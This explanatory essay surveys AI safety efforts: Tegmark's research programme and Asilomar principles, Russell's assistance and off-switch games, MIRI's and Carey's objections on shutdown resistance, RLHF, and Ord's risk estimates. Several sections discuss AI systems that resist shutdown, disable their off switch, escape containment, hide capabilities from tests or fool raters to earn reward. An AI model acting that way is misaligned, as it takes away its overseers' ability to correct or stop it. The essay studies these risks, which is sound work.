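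A system that rewrites itself is harder still. Ideally it would prove that each new version is safe before switching to it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so it has no straightforward way to prove that a successor that reasons the same way will reason correctly. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

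A system can pass verification and still do harm, because a proof shows only that the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be wrong. Validity is the study of such failures, and its central question is "Did I build the right system?" If designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof would have revealed the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. One suggestion is that a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, an idea Russell later made central to his own remedy.

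Security is about preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders. With very capable systems, the threat may also come from the system itself, so Russell and colleagues propose research on "containers" for AI that might behave badly outside them. The opening story of *Life 3.0* includes such a container. The Omegas, a secret team inside a company, use an AI called Prometheus to write programs that do paid online tasks. They do not fully understand these programs, so they run them inside a simulated computer with no internet connection. For a transcription task, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out, and the team then erases the memory and reinstalls the program.

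The container works because the task is simple. Tegmark has the Omegas consider selling computer games, which need full access to the customer's machine and so cannot run in the box. They decide the risk of escape is too great and give up that market, along with most other software, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They can afford to because they have the most advanced AI in the world and other ways to get rich. A company with a close rival might accept the risk.

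Control concerns what people can do after they have built the wrong system and switched it on. In the short term, this includes designing a self-driving car that can hand control safely to its driver. In the long term, it includes the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had studied. A "corrigible" AI system lets people switch it off, repurpose it or change how it makes decisions. Russell and colleagues thought theoretical and practical work on corrigibility looked tractable.

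Some of this agenda fitted later systems poorly. Russell and colleagues hoped to verify an AI system piece by piece, with separate modules for its predictions, its goals and its choices. A language model has no such modules. Its abilities are spread across billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can read its goals from them. Work on learning human preferences has remained more relevant, since training on human ratings, as with ChatGPT, is now routine.

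### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, the institute held a second conference at Asilomar in California. It opened with a two-day workshop where grant recipients discussed their progress. At the main conference, attendees then tried to settle what the field agreed on.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the Asilomar principles were chosen. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles and revised the list after surveying the people they had invited. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles and sometimes produced competing versions. All the participants then voted on each version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported, which left 23 principles.

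The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives the full list, which has since gathered 5,720 signatures. Several principles concern the questions on which the five books disagree.

- **Racing.** Principle 5 asks teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Principle 18 says that countries should avoid an arms race, but only in lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Limits of capability.** Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. It does not set a limit on how capable anyone may make it.
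- **Self-improving systems.** Principle 22 says that systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be subject to strict safety and control measures. It does not describe the measures or name anyone to enforce them.
- **Superintelligence.** Principle 23 is almost the same as Bostrom's common good principle, and adds that no single state or organisation should be the beneficiary.

People who signed the principles could disagree about what they meant. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted Principle 19 because he opposes all unjustified assumptions. But he thought it suggested that superhuman AI was imminent, and worried that this would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy supported the same principle because he thinks safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers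 do. If AI turns out to be less capable, he said, we will still be in great shape. That is true only if the preparation takes little attention away from other problems, which was Weld's concern.

The principles are not binding, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty. The organisers called them "aspirational goals" and material for discussion. The 90% rule also favoured broad wording, because a small minority could block anything specific. A proposal to slow AI development would almost certainly have failed at a conference attended by so many AI developers. MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares, reported that its own staff had signed the principles.

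### Why Tegmark did not treat developers as opponents

Tegmark needed AI researchers to do the safety work because they understood the systems, but most had never thought of safety as part of their job. If they had seen the subject as an attack on their field, few would have applied for grants or attended the conferences. Russell and colleagues report that people had already called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

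Tegmark also thought public controversy was making agreement harder. At the end of a long talk about space exploration in 2014, Musk answered a student's question by comparing developing AI to summoning a demon, and most of the press reported only that remark. In a passage of the book that *Too Short for a Blog Post, Too Long for a Tweet 503* (2025) reproduces, Tegmark complains that journalists had an incentive to emphasise divisions while he was trying to build consensus, and that provocative quotations without context made people on each side angry with the other. This helps explain why he kept the press out of the Puerto Rico conference.

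In 2015, Open Philanthropy, one of the programme's two funders, saw some risk that its grant would draw attention to AI safety and so lead to counterproductive regulation. But it expected the grants to reduce that risk on balance.

Cooperation gave the programme access to the people building AI, including the heads of leading laboratories, but limited its requests to things they were already willing to accept. This compromise was reasonable when the field barely existed and advanced AI seemed decades away, but it became less so as the companies' commercial interests grew.

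### What the programme built, and what it could not do

The programme helped to turn AI safety into a normal academic subject. Its call for proposals, the first formal one in the field, drew in mainstream researchers, including the president of the main professional association for AI. But Burden credits the attention that *Superintelligence* attracted and the success of deep learning with bringing talent and money into the field after 2014. Deep learning also gave researchers real systems to experiment on, whereas earlier work had been mostly theoretical. The grants probably sped up the field's growth, but it isn't known by how much.

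*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a direct descendant of the 2015 agenda. Tegmark and Russell both sat on its planning committee, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. Its glossary still distinguishes building the system right (verification) from building the right system. But verification no longer requires proof, and can be any qualitative or quantitative justification for thinking that a system meets its specification. The document covers risk assessment, development and control after deployment, but not policy research, which the 2015 agenda had included.

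*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updates the list. The table roughly matches the original problems with their closest current counterparts.

| Area | Problem in 2015 | Related problem in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system that learns or rewrites itself will meet its requirements | Testing models that can recognise a test and may hide what they can do |
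| Validity | A vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to collect it again | Chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs |
| Security | Containers for AI that might behave badly | Confining AI agents, and protecting them from hidden instructions that hijack them |
| Control | Systems that do not resist shutdown or correction | Interrupting agents while they run, and checking the AI systems that now oversee other AI systems |

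All four areas remain on the agenda. The problems have also become more practical, since developers now encounter them in products that people use. One of the new problems is that anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without supervision. Such models are only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Partly for this reason, the 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, or preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention fails to stop.

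The weakest part of Tegmark's plan looks to be its assumption about timing. Safety research had to finish before advanced AI arrived, but nothing in the programme made developers wait for it. Musk's whole donation was $10 million, while Casper and Mindermann expect AI investment in 2026 alone to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending on safety has also grown since 2015, but they still call for more so that safety research can keep pace with capabilities. Tegmark later called for a pause and then for a prohibition.

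More research funding would not have ensured that developers adopted safety measures. Research can make some precautions cheaper, but a developer in a race may still skip the expensive ones. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their clearest example is AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children. They consider the science of preventing it relatively mature, and say the main obstacles are that developers have not adopted common standards and that users can easily remove the safeguards from some models. Researchers can work on making safeguards harder to remove, but they can't force companies to install them.

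## How would Russell's redesign of AI keep machines under human control?

Tegmark's programme paid for research on making AI safe but left the basic design of AI alone. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wants to change that design because, he argues, a machine pursuing a fixed goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. He would replace it with a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences but is never sure it has understood them. Such a machine would have reasons to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off.

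### The standard model

AI researchers have usually called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay that restates the book's argument. He finds the same approach in economics, statistics and control engineering, where people also choose a quantity to maximise or minimise.

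The approach works in chess, where the rules define winning. In the wider world, Russell thinks people are very unlikely to state their objectives completely and correctly. For example, the software that chooses what people see on social media is typically designed to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell argues that such software will learn to change people, and that this may be contributing to political extremism.

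Russell traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence borrowed from human beings. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but he thinks machines should pursue ours. In the 1980s, researchers accepted that a machine could not be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions. He is puzzled that most still assumed it could be certain of its objective, even when it was recommending medical treatment and the patient, the doctor and the insurer might all want different things.

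### Three principles

Russell proposes three principles for a new kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

Under the first principle, the machine places no value on its own survival and does not adopt the preferences it learns about. For example, a household robot that watches people every morning should learn to make coffee without wanting to drink any itself.

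Russell's second principle, that the machine starts out uncertain about what people want, is the unusual one. This uncertainty matters when a person's behaviour can supply more evidence, because it may then be worth waiting or asking before acting. If the machine could never learn more, it could average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal, just as if it were certain.

In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Russell argues that a machine this unsure can still act, because a request for coffee is evidence that the person values coffee more than the machine had assumed. The machine does not need information about the person's other preferences in the house, provided it changes nothing else. Leaving things alone is usually safe because people have already arranged the world roughly to suit themselves.

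### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these ideas into a mathematical model three years before the book. Russell, a co-author, now calls the model an assistance game.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The human knows a parameter *θ*, which describes her preferences, while the robot has only a probability for each value *θ* might take. At every step, both players observe the state of the world *s*, choose actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ, and earn the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*). The robot must maximise the expected total of these rewards, with later ones counting for less.

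The robot learns about *θ* by watching the human. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring what someone wants from their behavior. That technique assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching, whereas in an assistance game the person has a reason to teach the robot.

For example, suppose a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that didn't know her tastes at first would infer from this that she strongly prefers paperclips, and would make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50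 to her.

Nobody has to program the teaching or the learning, because both follow from the shared reward. But finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation, because the robot must plan for everything it might come to believe about the person as well as everything that might happen in the world.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this approach to shutdown, which a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person it does not know. It has three options:

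- act at once, so that the person cannot intervene
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If the robot instead defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone.

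If the person errs 20% of the time, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is worth 3.2 (0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20), which is still better than the alternatives. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it no longer has an incentive to defer, because acting is worth 10 and deferring to the same person is worth only 8.

The table extends the example to other error rates. The last column shows how confident the robot must be that the action is good before it does better by acting alone.

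| How often the person errs | Value of deferring at 60% confidence | Confidence above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 | None; at certainty, acting and deferring tie |
| 1% | 5.9 | 99.5% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 97.4% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 88.9% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 75.0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot free information, which cannot make a rational decision worse. But the person's decision must depend on whether the action is good. If the person tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring in the example would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

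They also give a formula for the advantage of deferring over the next best option when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage is *σ*²*k* − |*μ*|*c*, where *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess and *k* measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. The incentive to defer therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as its estimate of the action's value moves further from zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error.

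A machine should sometimes refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not give the child an off switch. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), later work by Russell and others found that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every order. The danger is that a machine may be wrongly certain or treat competent adults like the toddler.

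Designers cannot avoid this danger by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that knows too little about what people want will propose the wrong actions. The loss grows with the number of actions it could choose from. The machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

### What happens when the machine has finished learning?

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, calls its main objection to Russell's redesign the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander explains it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), which also prints an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky.

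Suppose an AI has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off, which is evidence against the first theory. On Russell's account, the AI should let them take over, because they know what they want and it would only be guessing between the other two. MIRI points out that the AI could instead resist shutdown, find out which theory is right and act on it.

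The off-switch example shows why this could be attractive. If the robot can discover for itself whether the action is good, it can expect 6, compared with 3.2 from deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time. In the model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's decision is the only source of information. They warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

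This would do little harm if the AI learned the truth. But if all three theories are wrong, the AI will settle on a bad goal and have no further reason to defer to humans. If it can foresee that it will eventually stop deferring, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the true goal a probability of zero. An AI that ruled out no goal at the start would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. He added that if the AI settled on a slightly wrong goal that gave people 99.9% of what they wanted, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

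Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which may happen long before it is certain. He expects that an AI using any learning rule people now know how to write would stop with conclusions so far from human values that acting on them would destroy everything we care about. A perfect rule would produce a safe AI, but even that AI would not let people edit the rule.

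The two men largely agree that an AI will defer to people only while it has something useful to learn from them, but they disagree about what it will believe by the time it stops deferring. Russell's near-miss example is reassuring only if small errors in the goal have small effects, which he assumes in the example but does not show in general. His method protects people from a machine that is uncertain about what they want, but it gives much less protection if the way the machine learns is flawed.

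### What if the programmers make a mistake?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), based on research supported by MIRI, shows that a single wrong sign in the code can remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the paper's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*. Here *θ* represents the person's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

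In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54, so it always takes it. The error coincides with *θ* = 1 in 5% of all cases. The resulting loss of 50 averages 2.5 over all cases, which is more than the best possible outcome can gain.

Ordering the faulty machine to shut down does not help, because it still calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, whatever it infers about *θ* from the order.

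A hard-wired switch works better. The person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other. But this fails if the machine can avoid the situation where the switch works.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can check, rather than on all of the machine's assumptions about people being correct. Designers could add such a switch to a machine built on Russell's principles. But Carey's objection is still serious, because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* may not apply when they have.

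### Can a machine read preferences from behaviour?

People's behavior may not show what they want. Alexander spent a day writing and rewriting his article, frowning and occasionally cursing the keyboard, and asks whether this reveals a preference for doing so. People also want incompatible things, change their minds and regret their choices. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* describe humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed" and more, and list this under reasons for working hard.

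In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell argued that a method for finding preferences is progress even if nobody can write the preferences down. Someone who cannot guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a program that computes it. But mathematicians can prove that program correct because they have a definition of a square root, and there is no agreed definition of a person's true preferences to check a machine's answer against. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related objection that an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function, or numerical ranking of outcomes, even though the machine is unsure which one.

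Inference can fail even when a person knows exactly what she wants and makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. The person wants shape A and puts the block at the side, which also fits shape B.

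A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone expects this move for certain under A and half the time under B, so seeing it doubles the odds of A. If the robot began with a 25% belief in A, it now has a 40% belief and still builds B. Putting the block on top would only have confirmed its mistaken belief in B, so she has no move that can stop it.

The remedy is a robot that assumes the person is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot infers that a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one step of this reasoning is enough when every goal has some action that distinguishes it from the others, but many everyday goals probably have no such action.

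### Whose preferences should count?

The basic assistance game has only one human. If an action is worth +10 to a robot's owner and −20 to a neighbour, the owner has no reason to switch the robot off. Russell treats conflicts between people as an open problem. To add up preferences, a machine must compare one person's gain with another's loss. It must also decide how to treat the preferences of people who enjoy others' suffering or want to be richer than everyone around them. Researchers have extended assistance games to several people, but someone still has to choose the rule for settling disagreements.

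Preferences also change, and a machine might find it easier to alter what people want than to provide it. Russell considers this unsolved too.

These problems would greatly affect how such machines treated people from day to day, but they matter less for the risk of extinction. Almost everyone would prefer to survive, and a machine could learn that without a complete theory of fairness.

### Why today's large models work differently

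Developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT. They train a second program to predict how people would rate the model's answers, then train the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. RLHF is close to Russell's third principle because its evidence about human preferences comes from human behaviour. But it departs from the second, that the machine should be uncertain about those preferences, because training treats the predicted rating as the objective.

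*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes two consequences of training a model on human ratings. The model can earn a high rating by fooling the person who gives it. It also has little reason to ask what the user meant, because people usually rate one answer at a time.

Assistance games were hard to put into practice. A machine would have to plan while considering a vast number of possible goals, and it would need an accurate model of how people respond to it. Alexander added that modern AI gets its abilities from gradual adjustment during training, and that nobody knows where in this process to insert uncertainty about what people want. Russell replied that this is a limit of deep learning, which future systems might combine with methods that people can program directly.

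Laidlaw and colleagues made the first large advance on the technical problems. They built an assistance game in a world based on the computer game Minecraft, where an AI helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. A common training method failed because the AI learned early on that most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it built almost nothing. Their system, AssistanceZero, first predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches ahead for useful actions, much as the best Go programs do.

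A simulated person needed about 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. An AI trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

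Russell wanted machines to learn from corrections, as AssistanceZero did. But each house had an exact plan, so the researchers could count the correct blocks. Few human goals can be specified so exactly. The researchers also did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF or test whether it would let people switch it off.

For language models, they suggest that one model could play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain by asking questions. Fooling the user would not help, because the judge knows the task, but fooling the judge might. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a smaller change. It keeps ordinary training but gives less weight to rewards that the model and the human raters are unsure about.

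The theory has also progressed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another paper Russell co-wrote, gives the first efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games with proven performance guarantees. Over time, the human and the assistant are guaranteed about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. This limit applies to the worst case, and many real tasks may go better. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant's behaviour does not affect what the person wants, so it does not cover the manipulation on social media that worries Russell.

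### Why the book did not propose detailed rules

Russell did not think governments could simply order companies to build AI his way. According to a Cato Institute review, his book holds that nobody could yet give governments usable recommendations for keeping control of AI, because "safe and controllable" had no precise meaning. In 2019 nobody could write a test for AI systems like the one an inspector uses to check that a bridge will carry a stated load.

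Russell expected rules to follow once researchers supplied the definition. Regulators might then require software to follow approved design templates that researchers have shown to be safe. He also recommended professional codes of conduct, training for AI students in the new methods, and systems for reporting problems and correcting faulty software.

Russell saw commercial reasons for companies to accept strict standards early, since one serious failure could damage a whole industry. He also saw that competition discourages this, for example when car makers hurry to release the first fully autonomous vehicle.

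Russell worried more about enforcement, because a template doesn't stop people who ignore it, and governments have had little success in containing malicious software. He notes in the essay that the societies in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* solve the problem by banning intelligent machines altogether. He hoped that better institutions would make a less drastic solution possible.

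Doing the research first and writing the rules afterwards made more sense on Russell's timeline. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson quotes Russell's estimate of about eighty years to superintelligence, which Russell considered more conservative than the typical researcher's. Russell also warned that a single breakthrough could bring superintelligence suddenly. Companies released language models to hundreds of millions of people before there was an agreed template for a safe one, and by 2023 Russell was among those calling for a pause.

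His reason for waiting also applies only to rules about how to design a safe machine, which need a definition of safety. A government can require companies to report accidents, or limit the compute they use for training, without defining safety.

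## What institutions did Ord want the world to build?

Russell's remedy concerns only AI. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, treats AI as the largest of several human-made dangers. An engineered pandemic, for example, could wipe out humanity before anyone builds a well-designed AI. Ord therefore asks what kind of civilisation could manage all these dangers, including those nobody has thought of yet.

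Ord thinks human power has grown enormously while human wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all" (*The precipice*, 2020, a page of extracts from his book). Tegmark described the same gap, but his programme mainly paid for research, whereas Ord also wants to change governments, international bodies and the norms they follow. Ord does not want people to give up advanced technology, but he thinks the present level of danger cannot last. If the risk stayed at his estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving the next ten centuries.

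### Where the numbers come from

Natural dangers contribute almost nothing to Ord's estimate of total risk. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, as he explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. We have no such track record for AI or engineered diseases.

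The table compares his estimates with the number of recommendations he makes for each danger in Appendix F of the book. The counts come from *Thoughts on Toby Ord’s policy & research recommendations*, by the researcher Michael Aird, and leave out recommendations that apply to every risk.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Specific recommendations |
|---|---|---|
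| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 6 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

If the dangers are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. AI accounts for more than half of that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the combined risk from the next three rows at about 8%.

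Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of the overall risk from AI combines even odds of superhuman AI this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The even odds have some outside support, since surveys of AI experts and of the public both gave about the same odds, but the 20% is his own judgement. He reasoned that the people working on alignment were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so it was hard to justify more than 80% confidence in success. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an overall risk of 2% would also be a reasonable estimate and would call for much the same action.

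Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that a survey of machine learning researchers is weak evidence about whether AI is an existential risk, and that putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific than it is. Ord says in the book that he would "love to be pinned down", because other people can correct a number more easily than a vague phrase. That is a good reason to publish the estimates, but not to rely on small differences between them. If reasonable people can disagree by a factor of five, nobody can be sure that AI is more dangerous than engineered pandemics, whose risk Ord puts only three times lower, though both risks would still be far greater than that from asteroids.

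The estimates also cover more than extinction. Ord thinks an AI that took control might keep people alive because it found them interesting, but he would still count this as an existential catastrophe because people would no longer decide their own future. His figure for AI therefore includes some outcomes in which people survive, unlike the outcome in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report his overall 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction. The same mistake appears in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the government minister Andrew Leigh.

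### Safety first, then a long discussion

Ord proposes a three-stage strategy for humanity. It should first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then hold a "long reflection", an extended discussion of what kind of future would be best. It should pursue its potential only after that.

Reaching existential security involves dealing with immediate dangers and building lasting protection against later ones. Ord compares these tasks to putting out a fire and setting up a fire brigade. *What is existential security* quotes his example of why the protection has to last. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would survive for 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has already existed. But if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity would have about a 90% chance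 of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

This need not mean working harder in every century. An institution good at spotting new dangers would reduce the risk for as long as it lasted, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may eventually run out.

Ord hopes the long reflection will reach the best achievable compromise, though he does not expect complete agreement. He wants the discussion to happen before people are fighting over the result. Postponing it until humanity's survival is secure lets people with very different values cooperate on survival first.

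Cremer and Kemp argue that this order doesn't work, because people must know what humanity's potential is before they can say what threatens it. Someone who values technological progress may regard a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, while someone who cares most about equality may not. The objection is weaker for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid, so a good deal of the first stage could go ahead without settling it.

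This order is harder to keep if superintelligence arrives before the long reflection, because its developers will have to give it some goals before humanity has decided what it wants. They would need to build a system that left the question open, and to resist using it to impose their own answer. Ord's plan therefore depends on solving at least part of the alignment problem in the first stage, and on some institution that can restrain whoever controls the system.

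### Why nobody pays enough for protection

Protection from extinction is a global public good, which means everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. If a country with 5% of the world's population spends a billion dollars on preventing pandemics, it bears the whole cost, but 95% of the people it protects live elsewhere. Each government therefore has a reason to spend too little and hope others will spend more.

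Most of the people who would benefit have not been born. They can't vote or buy anything, so neither governments nor companies have much reason to serve them. According to the book-summary site Shortform, Ord also blames short-term politics and a habit of dismissing unprecedented dangers.

Ord said at a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business* that the world spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. Wiblin and colleagues cite the book's comparison of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, to an average McDonald's restaurant. The convention had four employees and a smaller budget than the restaurant.

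Leigh adds that companies can profit from a more capable AI, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to others, including their rivals. He also cites the economist Charles Jones's estimates of how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, the answer is at least 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing, and in his main version it is above 8%. The case for spending more therefore does not depend on the impersonal view.

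Ord identified another problem, which is particularly serious for AI. Developers will disagree about the danger, and those who think it is small will go ahead. If nine companies put the risk at 20% and stop, but a tenth puts it at 2% and continues, the world's safety depends on the tenth company's judgement. This is a strong argument for an institution that can bind every developer, but Ord did not propose one for AI.

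### The recommendations in Appendix F

The appendix collects about fifty recommendations from the book, most of them for research. The four on AI are:

- foster international collaboration on safety and risk management
- explore options for governing advanced AI
- do technical research on aligning advanced AI with human values
- do technical research on other aspects of safety, such as secure containment and tripwires.

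The last two largely repeat what Bostrom and Tegmark had already asked for. The first two are about institutions but do not describe any. They do not specify what a government should require of developers, when it should act or how it should check compliance.

Ord is much more precise about who has to act against other dangers and what would count as success. He wants to raise the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million and give it the power to investigate suspected breaches. He also wants companies that manufacture DNA to screen every order for dangerous pathogens, with international regulation if they do not all do so voluntarily.

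Four of Ord's general recommendations concern institutions for existential risk as a whole. He suggests exploring new international bodies, "both incremental and revolutionary". He also suggests investigating how democratic institutions could represent future generations, and whether deliberately or recklessly imposing a risk of human extinction could become an international crime. More firmly, he recommends that each major power appoint a senior official to register and respond to the existential risks it can realistically foresee in the next 20 years, but he does not give the official any powers.

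Ord deliberately left out the details. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is easy to create harmful policy, and even easier for an academic to write something that no government could carry out. He had noticed that people who diagnose a large problem well often promote the most obvious solution without examining it. He also wanted the book to last. On AI, he accepted that some work might achieve more once people knew what form advanced systems would take.

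This caution was reasonable in 2020, but a government that fully accepted Ord's argument about AI, the danger he ranks highest, would still have to work out what to do.

Aird likes Ord's list but focuses on what it omits. He finds it odd that Ord makes ten recommendations about natural risks but none specifically about dystopias or nanotechnology, which belong to a category Ord considers about 200 times as dangerous. Ord calls for more openness about accidents in biology laboratories, but not for stricter standards, better enforcement or a ban on the most dangerous experiments. For AI, Aird would add work on what human values are, more basic theoretical research, and closer examination of the arguments that AI is dangerous. He acknowledges that Ord may have meant the general wording to cover some of this. None of Aird's additions on AI would restrict its development either.

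### Would Ord slow AI down?

Ord writes that "it may be too difficult to prevent the development of a risky technology". He suggests instead speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. According to Cremer and Kemp, the book acknowledges that slowing or halting AI could help avoid the risk, but it recommends research on aligned AI rather than a delay or moratorium.

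Cremer and Kemp think Ord and others dismiss bans too easily. They argue that nobody has shown governments would find it easier to adjust the speeds of many connected technologies than to prohibit a few. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. But weather modification never had the commercial or military potential that AI has, so the example shows only that some bans can work.

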